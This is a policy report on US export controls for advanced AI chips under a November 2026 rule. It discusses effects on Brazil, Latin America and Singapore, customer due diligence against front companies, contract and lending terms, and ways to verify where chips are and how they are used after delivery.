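One buyer is Brazil's federal science ministry, which plans to spend about 1 billion reais (roughly $185 million) expanding the country's AI computing through the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. Queiroz says meeting the performance requirements could take thousands of processors. The whole budget would buy about 5,400 GPUs at the $34,000 each that Megaspeed reportedly paid. The rule has no general exemption for public buyers in Brazil, whereas government agencies in the UAE can buy without a license. Huawei's Ascend processors would be an obvious alternative, but BIS warned in 2025 that using certain Ascend chips anywhere could violate US rules.

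American cloud companies are better placed. In September 2024, Microsoft announced 14.7 billion reais of investment in Brazil over three years, and Amazon announced 10.1 billion reais through 2034. Their suppliers can keep shipping advanced chips if they file monthly reports on the equipment, its computing power and quantity, the recipient and the other parties to the transaction.

Scala Data Centers plans a complex called AI City in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul, with up to 4.75 GW of capacity. Like the landlords in Johor, it can avoid the license requirement by renting space to American companies that bring their own chips.

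The table shows how the two exemptions apply to these projects, assuming that ByteDance is the only large Chinese customer and that no other license exception applies.

| Project and chip buyer | Exemption for American companies | Exemption for recommender systems | License for new advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok site, Omnia buys | No | Lifts only the control on Chinese customers | Yes, decided case by case |
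| TikTok site, ByteDance buys | No | Does not help with a purchase | Yes, normally refused |
| Federal supercomputer | No | Not relevant | Yes, decided case by case |
| Microsoft or Amazon data center | Yes, if the seller reports | Not needed | No |
| AI City, Brazilian tenant buys | No | Not relevant | Yes, decided case by case |
| AI City, American tenant buys | Yes, if the seller reports | Not needed | No |

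### Tax breaks and the government's response

Brazil has tried to attract these projects by making imported equipment cheaper. The TikTok site is in an export processing zone, where companies can import equipment without paying several federal taxes. A separate scheme, Redata, is meant to attract data centers across the country. The version the government launched in September 2025 suspended federal taxes on data center equipment for companies that met certain conditions, such as offering at least 10 percent of their capacity to the Brazilian market. The TikTok site will not serve Brazilian users, so the export zone suits it better.

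A tax break on servers doesn't help a company that cannot import them. Queiroz points out that a Brazilian company with every available incentive could still face more obstacles than an American-controlled competitor in the same city. Much of Brazil's tax relief on advanced chips could therefore go to American companies, because they can get the chips most easily.

The Brazilian government's first public response was cautious. On 17 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that President Lula's administration was assessing the effects of the US restriction on chip imports. Omnia, one of the companies involved, has kept building.

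Brazil could offer to control reexports of advanced chips, which would address the diversion risk that BIS gives as its reason. But BIS named Malaysia even though that country has required permits for such reexports since July 2025. Brazil would probably also need to negotiate the conditions for its removal from the list, since BIS has published none.

### Mexico, Chile and Argentina

Mexico matters more for building AI servers than for using them. In October 2024, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn said it was building the world's largest factory for Nvidia's GB200 in Mexico. An ordinary assembler doesn't need a license to import chips into Mexico or to send finished servers to the United States. But under the November 2026 rule, it needs one to send the same servers to a Brazilian company, because that is a reexport to a named country.

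If the Commerce Secretary added Mexico to the list, that could hurt American data centers too. Foxconn is not an American company, so its chip deliveries would qualify for the exemption only if BIS treated the American customer for the servers as the ultimate consignee or end user. Otherwise, a slow license decision could delay servers bound for Texas. This gives Washington a strong reason to leave Mexico off the list, or at least to write a special exemption for assemblers.

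Chile's position is more like Brazil's, except that it has no TikTok project. American companies are among its largest investors. Amazon, for example, said in 2025 that it would spend more than $4 billion on data centers there. If Chile were added, Amazon could continue under the exemption, while Chilean cloud companies and universities would have to apply for licenses.

Argentina's most ambitious plan is still a letter of intent, which OpenAI and the Argentine company Sur Energy signed in October 2025. It covers a project of up to 500 MW, which they said could cost as much as $25 billion. The chips need no license under the current rule, provided no large Chinese customer will use them. If BIS named Argentina, it would matter whether OpenAI or Sur Energy bought the chips.

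Argentina has the advantage of being in Country Group A:5, but the UAE's experience shows that this status offers limited protection. BIS also named Singapore, although it was in A:6, another partner group.

Operators in all these countries already have to watch for large Chinese customers, some of which can look local. The Brazilian ride-hailing app 99 belongs to DiDi, which is headquartered in Beijing and also operates in Mexico and Chile. If a Mexican data center ordered 1,000 H100s to help DiDi predict demand and set fares, its supplier would need a license, because the computing power would exceed the threshold and the work is not obviously a recommender system.

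Chinese cloud companies also run their own services in the region. Huawei has offered cloud computing from Chile since 2019, and Alibaba opened its first Mexican data center in 2025. Both already needed licenses to buy advanced American chips for those sites, Huawei because it has been on the Entity List since 2019 and Alibaba because of the headquarters test.

BIS named Brazil even though no known smuggling case involves it, so the lack of known cases in Mexico, Chile and Argentina offers limited reassurance. If BIS named Brazil because of the TikTok project, a Chilean or Argentine developer could put its own country at risk of being named by signing a similar Chinese tenant. If BIS has undisclosed evidence of smuggling, turning away Chinese tenants might not reduce that risk.

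## What can a seller or operator find out about its customers?

A seller can usually find out whether a buyer exists, who its registered owners are and whether it has somewhere to run the chips. The seller will find it much harder to learn whom a nominee shareholder represents, or who will be renting the chips a year after delivery. Checks catch careless smugglers more often than careful ones. They also affect how BIS treats the seller if the chips are diverted.

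### From noticing red flags to looking for them

Under BIS's general guidance in part 732 of the EAR, a seller who sees no red flag has no duty to check what a customer says unless another rule requires it. The older red flags, which apply to almost any goods, include a buyer who won't say whether the product will stay in the country and a buyer who turns down routine installation and maintenance.

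A red flag does not prove that anything is wrong, but if the customer's answers do not resolve it, the seller should drop the sale or give BIS the facts and wait. BIS also warns companies against "self-blinding", or cutting off information that would normally reach them. The American software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty in July 2025 over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. According to the Justice Department, its head of sales in China had told colleagues to use an alias for the university in English and its real name only in Chinese characters.

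BIS added eight red flags in December 2024, mainly for sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Two of those in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) are also useful to data centers: an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies in November 2026, so a seller should compare the directors of any new Asian cloud company with the directors of those seven.

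BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued in May 2025, deals specifically with AI chips. According to Crowell & Moring, its red flags include a buyer that gives no final delivery or installation address, and a data center that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure for the chips. Reed Smith also mentions residential addresses and sudden jumps in orders.

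A sudden jump in orders is a weak sign of smuggling in this industry. Megaspeed's assets grew about ninetyfold in 2024, which should have led any supplier to ask questions. But the American cloud company CoreWeave, which has not been accused of smuggling, increased its revenue from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024. A seller who turned away every customer that grew this fast would lose much of the legitimate market.

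In the summary of its November 2026 rule, BIS writes that data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must "perform robust due diligence on their customers", and it does not limit this to customers who have raised a red flag. BIS does not explain there how much checking is enough, so a company that runs one database search and a company that hires investigators could both say they had complied.

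### The questions BIS asks about buyers in China

When BIS set conditions in January 2026 for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, it gave more detail about what it wants to know. These conditions do not apply to a sale in Singapore or Brazil, but they are a useful model for an application there because BIS will probably want to know much the same things.

The exporter has to send the Bureau of Industry and Security a description of how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and protects its building. It must also list any customers who will rent the chips remotely and are located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. The exporter can get this information from the buyer or from anyone else in the transaction who knows it.

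If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify what will happen to the AI models that customers train. The buyer may not transfer a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to anyone BIS does not already know about unless BIS agrees. The buyer also may not give military users or weapons programs remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. A list of tenants would not cover these risks, because a customer can take a finished model elsewhere, as the Chinese engineers in Malaysia reportedly planned to do.

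BIS says it will routinely confirm that exporters' certifications are accurate. It expected the rule to add about 100 license applications a year, and it estimates that submitting an application takes 29.7 minutes. That may be enough time to fill in the form, but not to trace a parent company through two offshore jurisdictions.

### A new company in Singapore orders 1,000 GPUs

Suppose a company that registered in Singapore three months ago asks a server distributor for 1,000 H100s. Its only shareholder is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. The buyer says it will rent the chips to local businesses. At the $34,000 per GPU that Megaspeed reportedly paid, the order is worth $34 million.

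The distributor needs a license because the chips are going to Singapore. It has to find out enough about the customer to complete the application accurately, since giving BIS false information is itself a violation. The identity of the customer's parent company matters most, because BIS will normally refuse the license if the parent is Chinese.

The distributor can start with Singapore's company register, which shows the directors, shareholders, registered address and paid-up capital for a small fee. Singapore also requires most companies to record anyone who controls more than 25 percent of them, but the public cannot search those records, so the distributor should ask the buyer for a copy of the buyer's record. It should also ask for the holding company's share register, certified by the agent that maintains it, because the British Virgin Islands does not publish shareholders' names.

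Some of the names may be nominees. Every Singapore company needs at least one director who lives there, so foreign owners often hire one from a corporate services firm, which is lawful. The distributor needs to know who instructs that director, and it can ask to see the nominee agreement.

A buyer's **headquarters** can be harder to establish than its ownership. Greenberg Traurig advises sellers to identify a buyer's parent and headquarters before shipment. But BIS's March 2024 corrections to its chip rules gave no guidance on how to determine where a company is headquartered, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*. A registered address is weak evidence, since thousands of companies can share one.

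*Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010) offers a possible model. The Supreme Court ruled that, for the purpose of a lawsuit, a company's principal place of business is its "nerve center", the place where senior officers direct and coordinate its activities. BIS does not have to follow that decision, but the distributor can gather the same kind of evidence by asking where the chief executive lives, where the board meets and who approves large payments. If the chief executive of the Singapore company works from Shenzhen and needs approval from colleagues there to spend $34 million, the distributor should not rely on the Singapore address.

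The next thing to check is whether the buyer has **somewhere to run the chips**. A typical eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts:

1,000 ÷ 8 = 125 servers

125 × 10.2 kW = 1,275 kW

With another 30 percent for cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 1.7 MW. A new company probably rents this space, so it should have a lease that states the power supply and when it will be available. The distributor should call the landlord, using a number it found itself, to confirm that the lease is real and that the racks can cool such dense equipment.

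A buyer with a genuine lease can still order more GPUs than its site can hold. It could show the same 1.7 MW to five distributors and order 1,000 GPUs from each, with room for only 1,000 in total. Each order would pass the distributor's check. The landlord might notice if all five distributors called, and Nvidia might notice if it compared their orders, but a single distributor could not.

The distributor also has to ask **who will use the chips**. A single Chinese tenant that rented all 1,000 would exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The buyer should be able to name its expected customers and say whether any will resell the computing power. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies collect basic information from foreign customers, including their source of payment and the internet addresses they connect from. A distributor could reasonably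 expect a cloud company in Singapore to collect the same information.

It can also test whether the business plan makes sense. If the buyer rented out every GPU all year at $2 an hour, its revenue would be:

1,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 = about $17.5 million

The buyer ought to know which local businesses will spend that much. If its only letters of interest come from two small design firms, it probably has another customer in mind. If the buyer says its customers will run recommender systems, the distributor should ask for a signed statement and some technical detail.

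**The payment route** is often the best clue to a hidden parent. A company can register in Singapore with one dollar of capital, so the $34 million has to come from a shareholder, a lender or a customer. If an unrelated company in Hong Kong offers to pay, the distributor should find out why. A large advance payment from a single Chinese customer may mean the customer is the real buyer.

The EAR require the distributor to keep **records** for five years, but questions about a chip can arise much later, so it is safer to keep them for as long as the chips are running and five years after that. The records should show what the distributor asked, what it learned and why it thought each red flag was resolved. They should include dated copies of register entries, because the entries change.

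The table shows how the distributor might act on what it learns.

| What the distributor learns | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| A Singaporean family owns the parent, and the lease and customers are genuine | Apply for a license, which BIS will decide case by case |
| A software company in Hangzhou owns the parent | Stop, or apply and expect a refusal |
| The parent is Singaporean, but a Chinese AI developer will rent 900 of the GPUs | Name the developer in the application, which BIS will decide case by case |
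| The owners are Singaporean, but the site has only 300 kilowatts | Hold the order until the buyer explains where the other servers will go |
| The buyer will not say who owns the parent | Decline the order, or put the problem to BIS before going further |

### The 50 percent affiliates rule

The ownership check may soon also have to cover stakes held by companies on the Entity List. In September 2025, BIS published a rule that automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. Until then, BIS treated a listed company's subsidiary as a separate buyer unless it had listed the subsidiary too. BIS (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, during trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension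 through 10 January 2027, so the rule could return within weeks.

Sellers would have to add up the stakes of all listed owners. Kharon, which sells data on corporate ownership and other risks, gives an example with four companies. Listed companies A and B own 35 percent and 15 percent of company C, so C is covered. If C owns half of company D, D is covered too. A seller who multiplied the percentages would get a different answer:

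50% × 50% = 25%

Once listed companies own at least 50 percent of C, BIS treats C as restricted and counts C's whole stake in D, not just the listed companies' indirect share.

The rule, which BIS has suspended, also contains a new red flag. A seller that knows a listed company owns part of a buyer would have to find out how much, and would need a license if it couldn't. Missing information would therefore block a sale that might have been lawful. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, told BIS that the rule's broad scope could restrict legitimate trade and make American companies less competitive (SIA, 2025).

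That objection is weaker for advanced chips going to Singapore, because those chips need a license anyway. The affiliates rule would affect the data center's other equipment more, such as network switches and spare parts.

The table compares it with the headquarters test for different owners of the Singapore company.

| Owner of the Singapore company | Meets the headquarters test? | Covered by the affiliates rule if it resumes? |
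|---|---|---|
| An unlisted Chinese company with 100 percent | Yes | No |
| Two listed Singapore companies with 35 and 15 percent | Not because of these stakes | Yes |
| An unlisted Chinese investor with 20 percent | Not normally | No |
| A Chinese citizen living in Singapore with 100 percent | Probably not, if the company is run from Singapore | No |

The last two owners could still cause problems. The 20 percent investor may have a veto over the company's decisions, and BIS expects sellers to find out about such stakes. The Chinese citizen does not live in China and is not a parent company, so nationality alone should not decide the matter. But if a company in Shenzhen supplied the money and gives the orders, the citizen may be its nominee.

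During the suspension, a seller cannot assume that an unlisted subsidiary is safe to sell to. According to Kharon, BIS warns that using a subsidiary as a front for its listed parent would probably violate the existing rules. A large minority stake held by a listed company is also a reason to ask more questions.

### Why a careful seller can still miss the real buyer

The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC seems to have missed a front company, even though it has far more money and expertise than a server distributor. According to the House Select Committee on China, Huawei used a company called Sophgo as a front to obtain millions of AI chip dies (unpackaged pieces of silicon) from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC had cut Sophgo off when a teardown of a Huawei processor revealed a TSMC die, long after accepting the company as a customer.

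A nominee can defeat the ownership check in a similar way. If a Singapore resident holds the shares under a private agreement with a Chinese company and lies about it, every document the distributor collects can still be genuine. The only record of the arrangement may be a copy of the agreement kept in Shenzhen. The source of the money is harder to hide, but a buyer can disguise it by borrowing from a lender that appears independent.

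Resellers make end users harder to identify, because each company may honestly know only its immediate customer. For example, a distributor might sell to a cloud company, which rents 300 GPUs to a reseller, which divides them among dozens of users. Prosecutors allege that a Japanese front company bought servers for Megaspeed. If they are right, even a supplier that had stopped selling to a customer could end up supplying it through another company.

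Customers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A cloud company may fear that a distributor will pass its client list to a competitor. It could instead send the names directly to BIS, which must usually keep information from license applications confidential. An independent auditor could also check the list and report only whether it contains any Chinese companies. Chinese law can make cooperation harder, because since 2021 the Data Security Law has barred companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval.

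Small operators have the most trouble checking their customers. Amazon can pay specialists to read Chinese company filings, while a cloud company with ten employees may have only an accountant who checks sanctions lists once a week. BIS could help by publishing minimum checks for rentals of different sizes. For now, a small operator's most realistic protection is to avoid customers whose background it cannot establish, even though this will exclude some honest ones.

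### What a contract can add

Morrison Foerster advises data center operators and cloud companies to assess how the November 2026 rule affects their contracts. Many standard terms don't address the relevant risk. In Amazon's cloud agreement, for example, customers promise that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is on a list of restricted parties. An unlisted AI company headquartered in Beijing could truthfully make that promise. A contract written for the new rule needs to cover the customer's headquarters, its ultimate parent and any Chinese ownership.

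The contract should also require the customer to report changes before they happen. If the Singapore company is sold to a Chinese group in 2027, the distributor's original checks will be out of date. Thirty days' notice would give the distributor time to stop pending deliveries. Notice helps an operator renting out the chips only if the contract also lets it suspend the customer immediately. Otherwise the operator may have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the EAR.

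Banning subletting without consent helps an operator find out who is buying through resellers. The operator can agree to a reseller on condition that the reseller imposes the same terms on its own customers and names them on request. Audit rights let the operator enforce these conditions. The operator can see how many GPUs a customer has reserved without reading the customer's data, but it may need the reseller's billing records to learn who used them.

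The parties also have to decide who pays if BIS refuses a license, and an English case from 1957 shows the danger of leaving this unclear. A Finnish company sold ants' eggs for delivery once it had an export license, and told the buyer that getting one was a formality. The authorities refused the license, and the company had to pay damages because the court found that it had promised to obtain one. Courts in Singapore often look to English decisions on contracts.

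Suppose the buyer in the $34 million order pays a 20 percent deposit, or $6.8 million. The contract could make the sale conditional on the license, so that a refusal cancels the order and the buyer gets its deposit back. The distributor may resist if it has already committed to buy the servers from its own supplier. It could keep part of the deposit to cover that cost, or wait for the license before ordering. The buyer has a similar problem with its landlord and should try to delay the start of the lease until BIS has decided.

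A distributor can recover little money from a customer that breaks its contract if the customer has no assets. But if the customer signed a false statement about where the chips would go, that statement could still give the police evidence in Singapore, where prosecutors have already charged server buyers with fraud.

### What lenders and investors look for

A bank financing the Singapore company needs most of the same information as the distributor, because General Prohibition Ten applies to lenders too. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that BIS's May 2025 policy statement also addressed the risk that American financial institutions might support the training of AI models for foreign military intelligence or weapons programs. In October 2024, BIS advised banks to check customers against its lists and review transactions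 for red flags, but it did not generally expect them to investigate every payment before it went through.

The bank also has to think about what it could sell if the borrower defaulted. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia H100s as part of the collateral, and other lenders have since made similar loans. If CoreWeave defaulted on a loan for chips in the United States, its lenders could sell them to another American data center without an export license. A bank that seized 1,000 H100s in Singapore would need a license to sell them to another Singaporean company.

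Delay and a smaller group of buyers would both reduce the price. Suppose the bank had lent $20 million against the $34 million of chips and could recover only half their original cost:

$34 million × 50% = $17 million

The bank would lose $3 million before legal and storage costs, even if the borrower had followed every rule. The bank might therefore lend less at the start, or wait to lend until BIS grants the license.

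Shareholders usually know less than lenders because they cannot demand to see a tenant's contract. Companies listed in the United States must disclose material risks, but investors can learn little about how much money is at stake from a general warning that export rules may change. The amount often becomes clear only after the rules change. When the U.S. government began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and commitments to its suppliers. AMD recorded a charge of about $800 million for a similar product.

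A filing sometimes gives earlier warning of a penalty. The hard-drive maker Seagate disclosed in October 2022 that BIS was preparing to charge it over sales to Huawei. Six months later, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over five years. For an investor, the fine could have mattered less than the suspended export ban BIS also imposed, which could take effect if Seagate broke the agreement.

Data center companies could tell investors more without naming their customers. They could publish the share of their revenue from companies that meet the headquarters test, and how much of their planned capacity depends on chips that need a license. Figures like these might have helped investors in YTL Power, who had to guess about its business with Megaspeed.

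## What can be verified after the chips are delivered?

Outsiders can check fairly well whether a delivered chip is still in the right country. Finding out who is using it is harder, because most of the records belong to the data center's operator. The hardest thing to verify is what the user is computing. The November 2026 rule partly depends on knowing that, because BIS exempts recommender systems from its control on Chinese customers.

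### Visiting the data center

BIS completed more than 1,500 visits, which it calls end-use checks, worldwide in fiscal year 2023, across all types of controlled products. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) argues that even this would leave BIS short of resources and recommends reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports.

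BIS also needs the host government to cooperate. Under a 2022 policy, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. An operator could therefore lose its suppliers because a government ministry delayed a check.

An inspector does not have to examine every machine. Suppose an operator should have 1,000 servers and 100 of them are gone. The inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the shipping records and asks to see those servers. The chance that all 30 are there is:

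0.9³⁰ = about 4%

The inspector therefore has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one server missing. If only 10 servers were gone, the chance would fall to about 26 percent. A small sample can catch an operator that has shipped out a large part of its stock, but it will often miss one that has sold only a few servers.

Checking serial numbers works only if the inspector chooses which ones to check and confirms that the machines are real. In the server maker case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers. Switching on a server and reading the identity stored in each processor would be a better test than reading the label on the case.

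Nvidia says it will keep checking customer sites after shipment, according to Newsday. Its engineers know the equipment better than a government officer does, but they are inspecting a customer that Nvidia may hope to sell to again. Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit independent auditors, which it does not do now. Video inspections would cost less, but an operator could stage the scene or use AI to fake the footage.

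### Timing a signal

A trusted server can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, so that the server knows which chip answered. No signal travels faster than light, which puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and a signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way:

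5 × 300 km = 1,500 km at the speed of light

5 × 200 km = 1,000 km in fiber

Suppose a server in Singapore times replies from a chip that should be in neighboring Johor. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is about 1,900 km away at its nearest point, counting the island of Hainan. The 1,500 km limit is safer than one based on the speed of signals in fiber, because part of the route could be a radio link, which is faster.

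The table shows how quickly chips in other places would have to reply if the trusted server is in the same city. The distances are approximate.

| Where the chip should be | Distance to mainland China | A reply within this time rules China out |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | 130 km | 0.9 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 5.3 milliseconds |
| Johor | 1,900 km | 12.7 milliseconds |
| Abu Dhabi | 2,400 km | 16 milliseconds |
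| Jakarta | 2,700 km | 18 milliseconds |
| Pecém, Brazil | 12,000 km | 80 milliseconds |

The method is therefore easy to use in Brazil but difficult in northern Vietnam, where the trusted server would have to be very close to the chip.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. When the network is busy, a 40-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Johor or one in Shenzhen. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. If a chip never replies quickly, that is a reason to send an inspector. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, interference also tends to leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations.

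Signal timing can locate a server to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Much of Johor is within 20 miles of Singapore, so signal timing could miss a server moved between them, even though the move is a reexport that now needs a license. It also could not reliably show that a server had been moved to a neighboring data center.

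CSET researchers compared signal timing with other methods, including GPS, video and inventory software, to find one that was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, says that only signal timing and physical inspection met all four criteria. When the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections for following up suspicious results.

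GPS is more precise than signal timing but easier to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from IAPS, the think tank that also published Avellar's guide. A smuggler with enough skill and money could still fool signal timing and make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

It also cannot find a chip that nobody has switched on, so it would not have found the processors while the Texas network was relabelling them in warehouses. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

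### Nvidia's tracking tool

The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers give owners a way to prove that their chips are not in China. By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that would be optional and would use signal delays to indicate which country a chip was in, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*).

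On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that its records are used in BIS audits. For comparison, Megaspeed alone reportedly bought 136,000 GPUs.

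A small program that the operator installs on each server sends Nvidia data about the processors' condition. On newer processors, the program also runs a daily integrity check called attestation. Each processor signs a report on its own firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and Nvidia compares the report with the values it expects. A pass shows that the processor is genuine and its firmware is unaltered.

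Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The tool can monitor an H100 but cannot attest it, which leaves a gap for data centers that bought most of their chips in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia's technical introduction does not explain how the tool establishes location. Operators can group servers by site, but an operator's own statement of where a server is would be much weaker evidence than a timed signal.

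Smugglers will not install the program, but it could still help expose them if Nvidia compared the chips that report with the chips it sold. If a cloud company bought 1,000 GPUs and only 700 ever reported, Nvidia could ask about the other 300. Nvidia would need to know which serial numbers each customer received, but its chips often reach customers through server makers and distributors. The central chip register that IAPS suggests would help with this.

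Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply, which chips the requirement covers or what will happen to companies that refuse, according to Voltgrid News. Nvidia may be able to pressure them through its partner program. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to become official partners. But in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged to the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

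### The Chip Security Act

Congress could legally require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In mid-November, members of Congress were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defense bill, which was due to be finished in December.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. The department could choose signal timing or accept regular audits at the buyer's site, so the mechanism need not be part of the chip. It would have to show reliably, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone had diverted the chip.

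The bill also covers reexports and in-country transfers, so it seems to apply to sales of used chips. A Malaysian operator that wanted to sell its H100s in 2028 might have to arrange a site audit, because those chips do not support Nvidia's attestation. The audit would be another cost for a lender that had accepted the chips as collateral.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia's decision to make its own tool mandatory weakens the argument that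 tracking is impossible.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues instead that the bill is too weak, because it calls for "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for, while nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. Rehman has no legal training, but the dummy servers in the server maker case support this objection if prosecutors are right about them.

### Who is using the chips?

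Even a perfect location check would not have caught the rentals in Malaysia and Indonesia, because the chips did not move. *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage and a risk*, published in Tech Policy Press, makes this objection with the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

Operators can see different things depending on what they sell. A landlord, such as YTL in the arrangement reported in Johor, can see how much electricity the servers draw, who enters the building and how much data passes through its network. It normally cannot see the customer accounts on the servers, so even if it answers BIS honestly, it may be unable to say who uses the chips. The company that owns the servers knows who pays and how many processors each customer has, but it may not know who uses them if the customer is a reseller.

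**Bills** can mislead an operator that uses them to check the 12 million TPP threshold. Suppose a Chinese customer's bill for a 30-day month shows 500,000 hours of H100 use:

500,000 ÷ 720 hours = 694 H100s on average

That is below the limit of about 758 H100s. But the customer would get the same bill for using 1,000 H100s, well above the limit, for 500 hours, or about three weeks. So the operator needs records of the largest number of processors the customer had at any one time.

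**Network records** contain the internet addresses that customers connect from. A login from Shenzhen is a reason to ask questions. An engineer in Shenzhen can also connect through an office in Kuala Lumpur, so a login from there does little to rule out a user in China. Customers usually encrypt their traffic, so the operator sees its volume and destination but not its contents.

Volume is a poor guide to whether a finished model has left the country. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer would take:

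671 × 8 ÷ 10 = 537 seconds, or about 9 minutes

A busy cloud company might not notice. It would have even less chance of noticing a hard drive in an engineer's luggage.

### What are they computing?

An operator can learn something about a customer's work from hardware measurements, without reading any files. Nvidia's tool records power use, how busy the processors are, and how fast data moves through their memory and between them. Training a large language model usually keeps many processors busy for weeks, with regular pauses to exchange results. The load on a service that answers the public's questions tends to rise and fall with the time of day.

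*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argued that cloud companies could use information like this to identify large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) considered more secure methods, including monitoring devices that inspectors could attach to the chips, but cautioned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

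Avellar's 2026 guide covers methods that could be ready within about a year. To check how chips are used, it proposes comparing a customer's declared use with public information about its business. This might expose a small design firm that says it needs 1,000 GPUs. It would be little help with ByteDance, which could declare that the chips are for its recommender systems and use them to develop language models instead.

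Recommender systems used to be easier to recognize. Many store enormous tables about users and products and look up a few entries for each prediction, which keeps memory and network connections busy but leaves much of the processor's arithmetic capacity unused. Language-model training instead involves long stretches of heavy arithmetic.

Newer recommenders look more like language models. *RankMixer* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a redesign at ByteDance that raised the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed used by a recommender from 4.5 percent to 45 percent. Meta reported about 40 percent when it trained its largest Llama 3 language model, so an operator could not tell such a recommender from language-model training by this measurement alone.

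A working recommender needs a steady supply of new click data and sends its results to a live app or shop. The operator could ask the customer to show these connections as further evidence. An independent auditor could also examine the software under a confidentiality agreement and tell the operator only whether it qualifies for the exemption.

The exemption covers only exclusive use, which a single audit cannot confirm because a customer could run recommendations during the audit and train a chatbot the following week. The operator would be safer if it ran the exempt work on separate servers, controlled what software the customer could install there and arranged audits at short notice. Few customers would accept these terms for all their computing, but ByteDance might for one group of servers if the alternative were a license application.

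BIS treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so operators cannot safely avoid the problem by collecting less information. But a small operator that records power use for maintenance may not know what its tenants are computing, and BIS has not said how closely it expects operators to study such records.

### Security, privacy and cost

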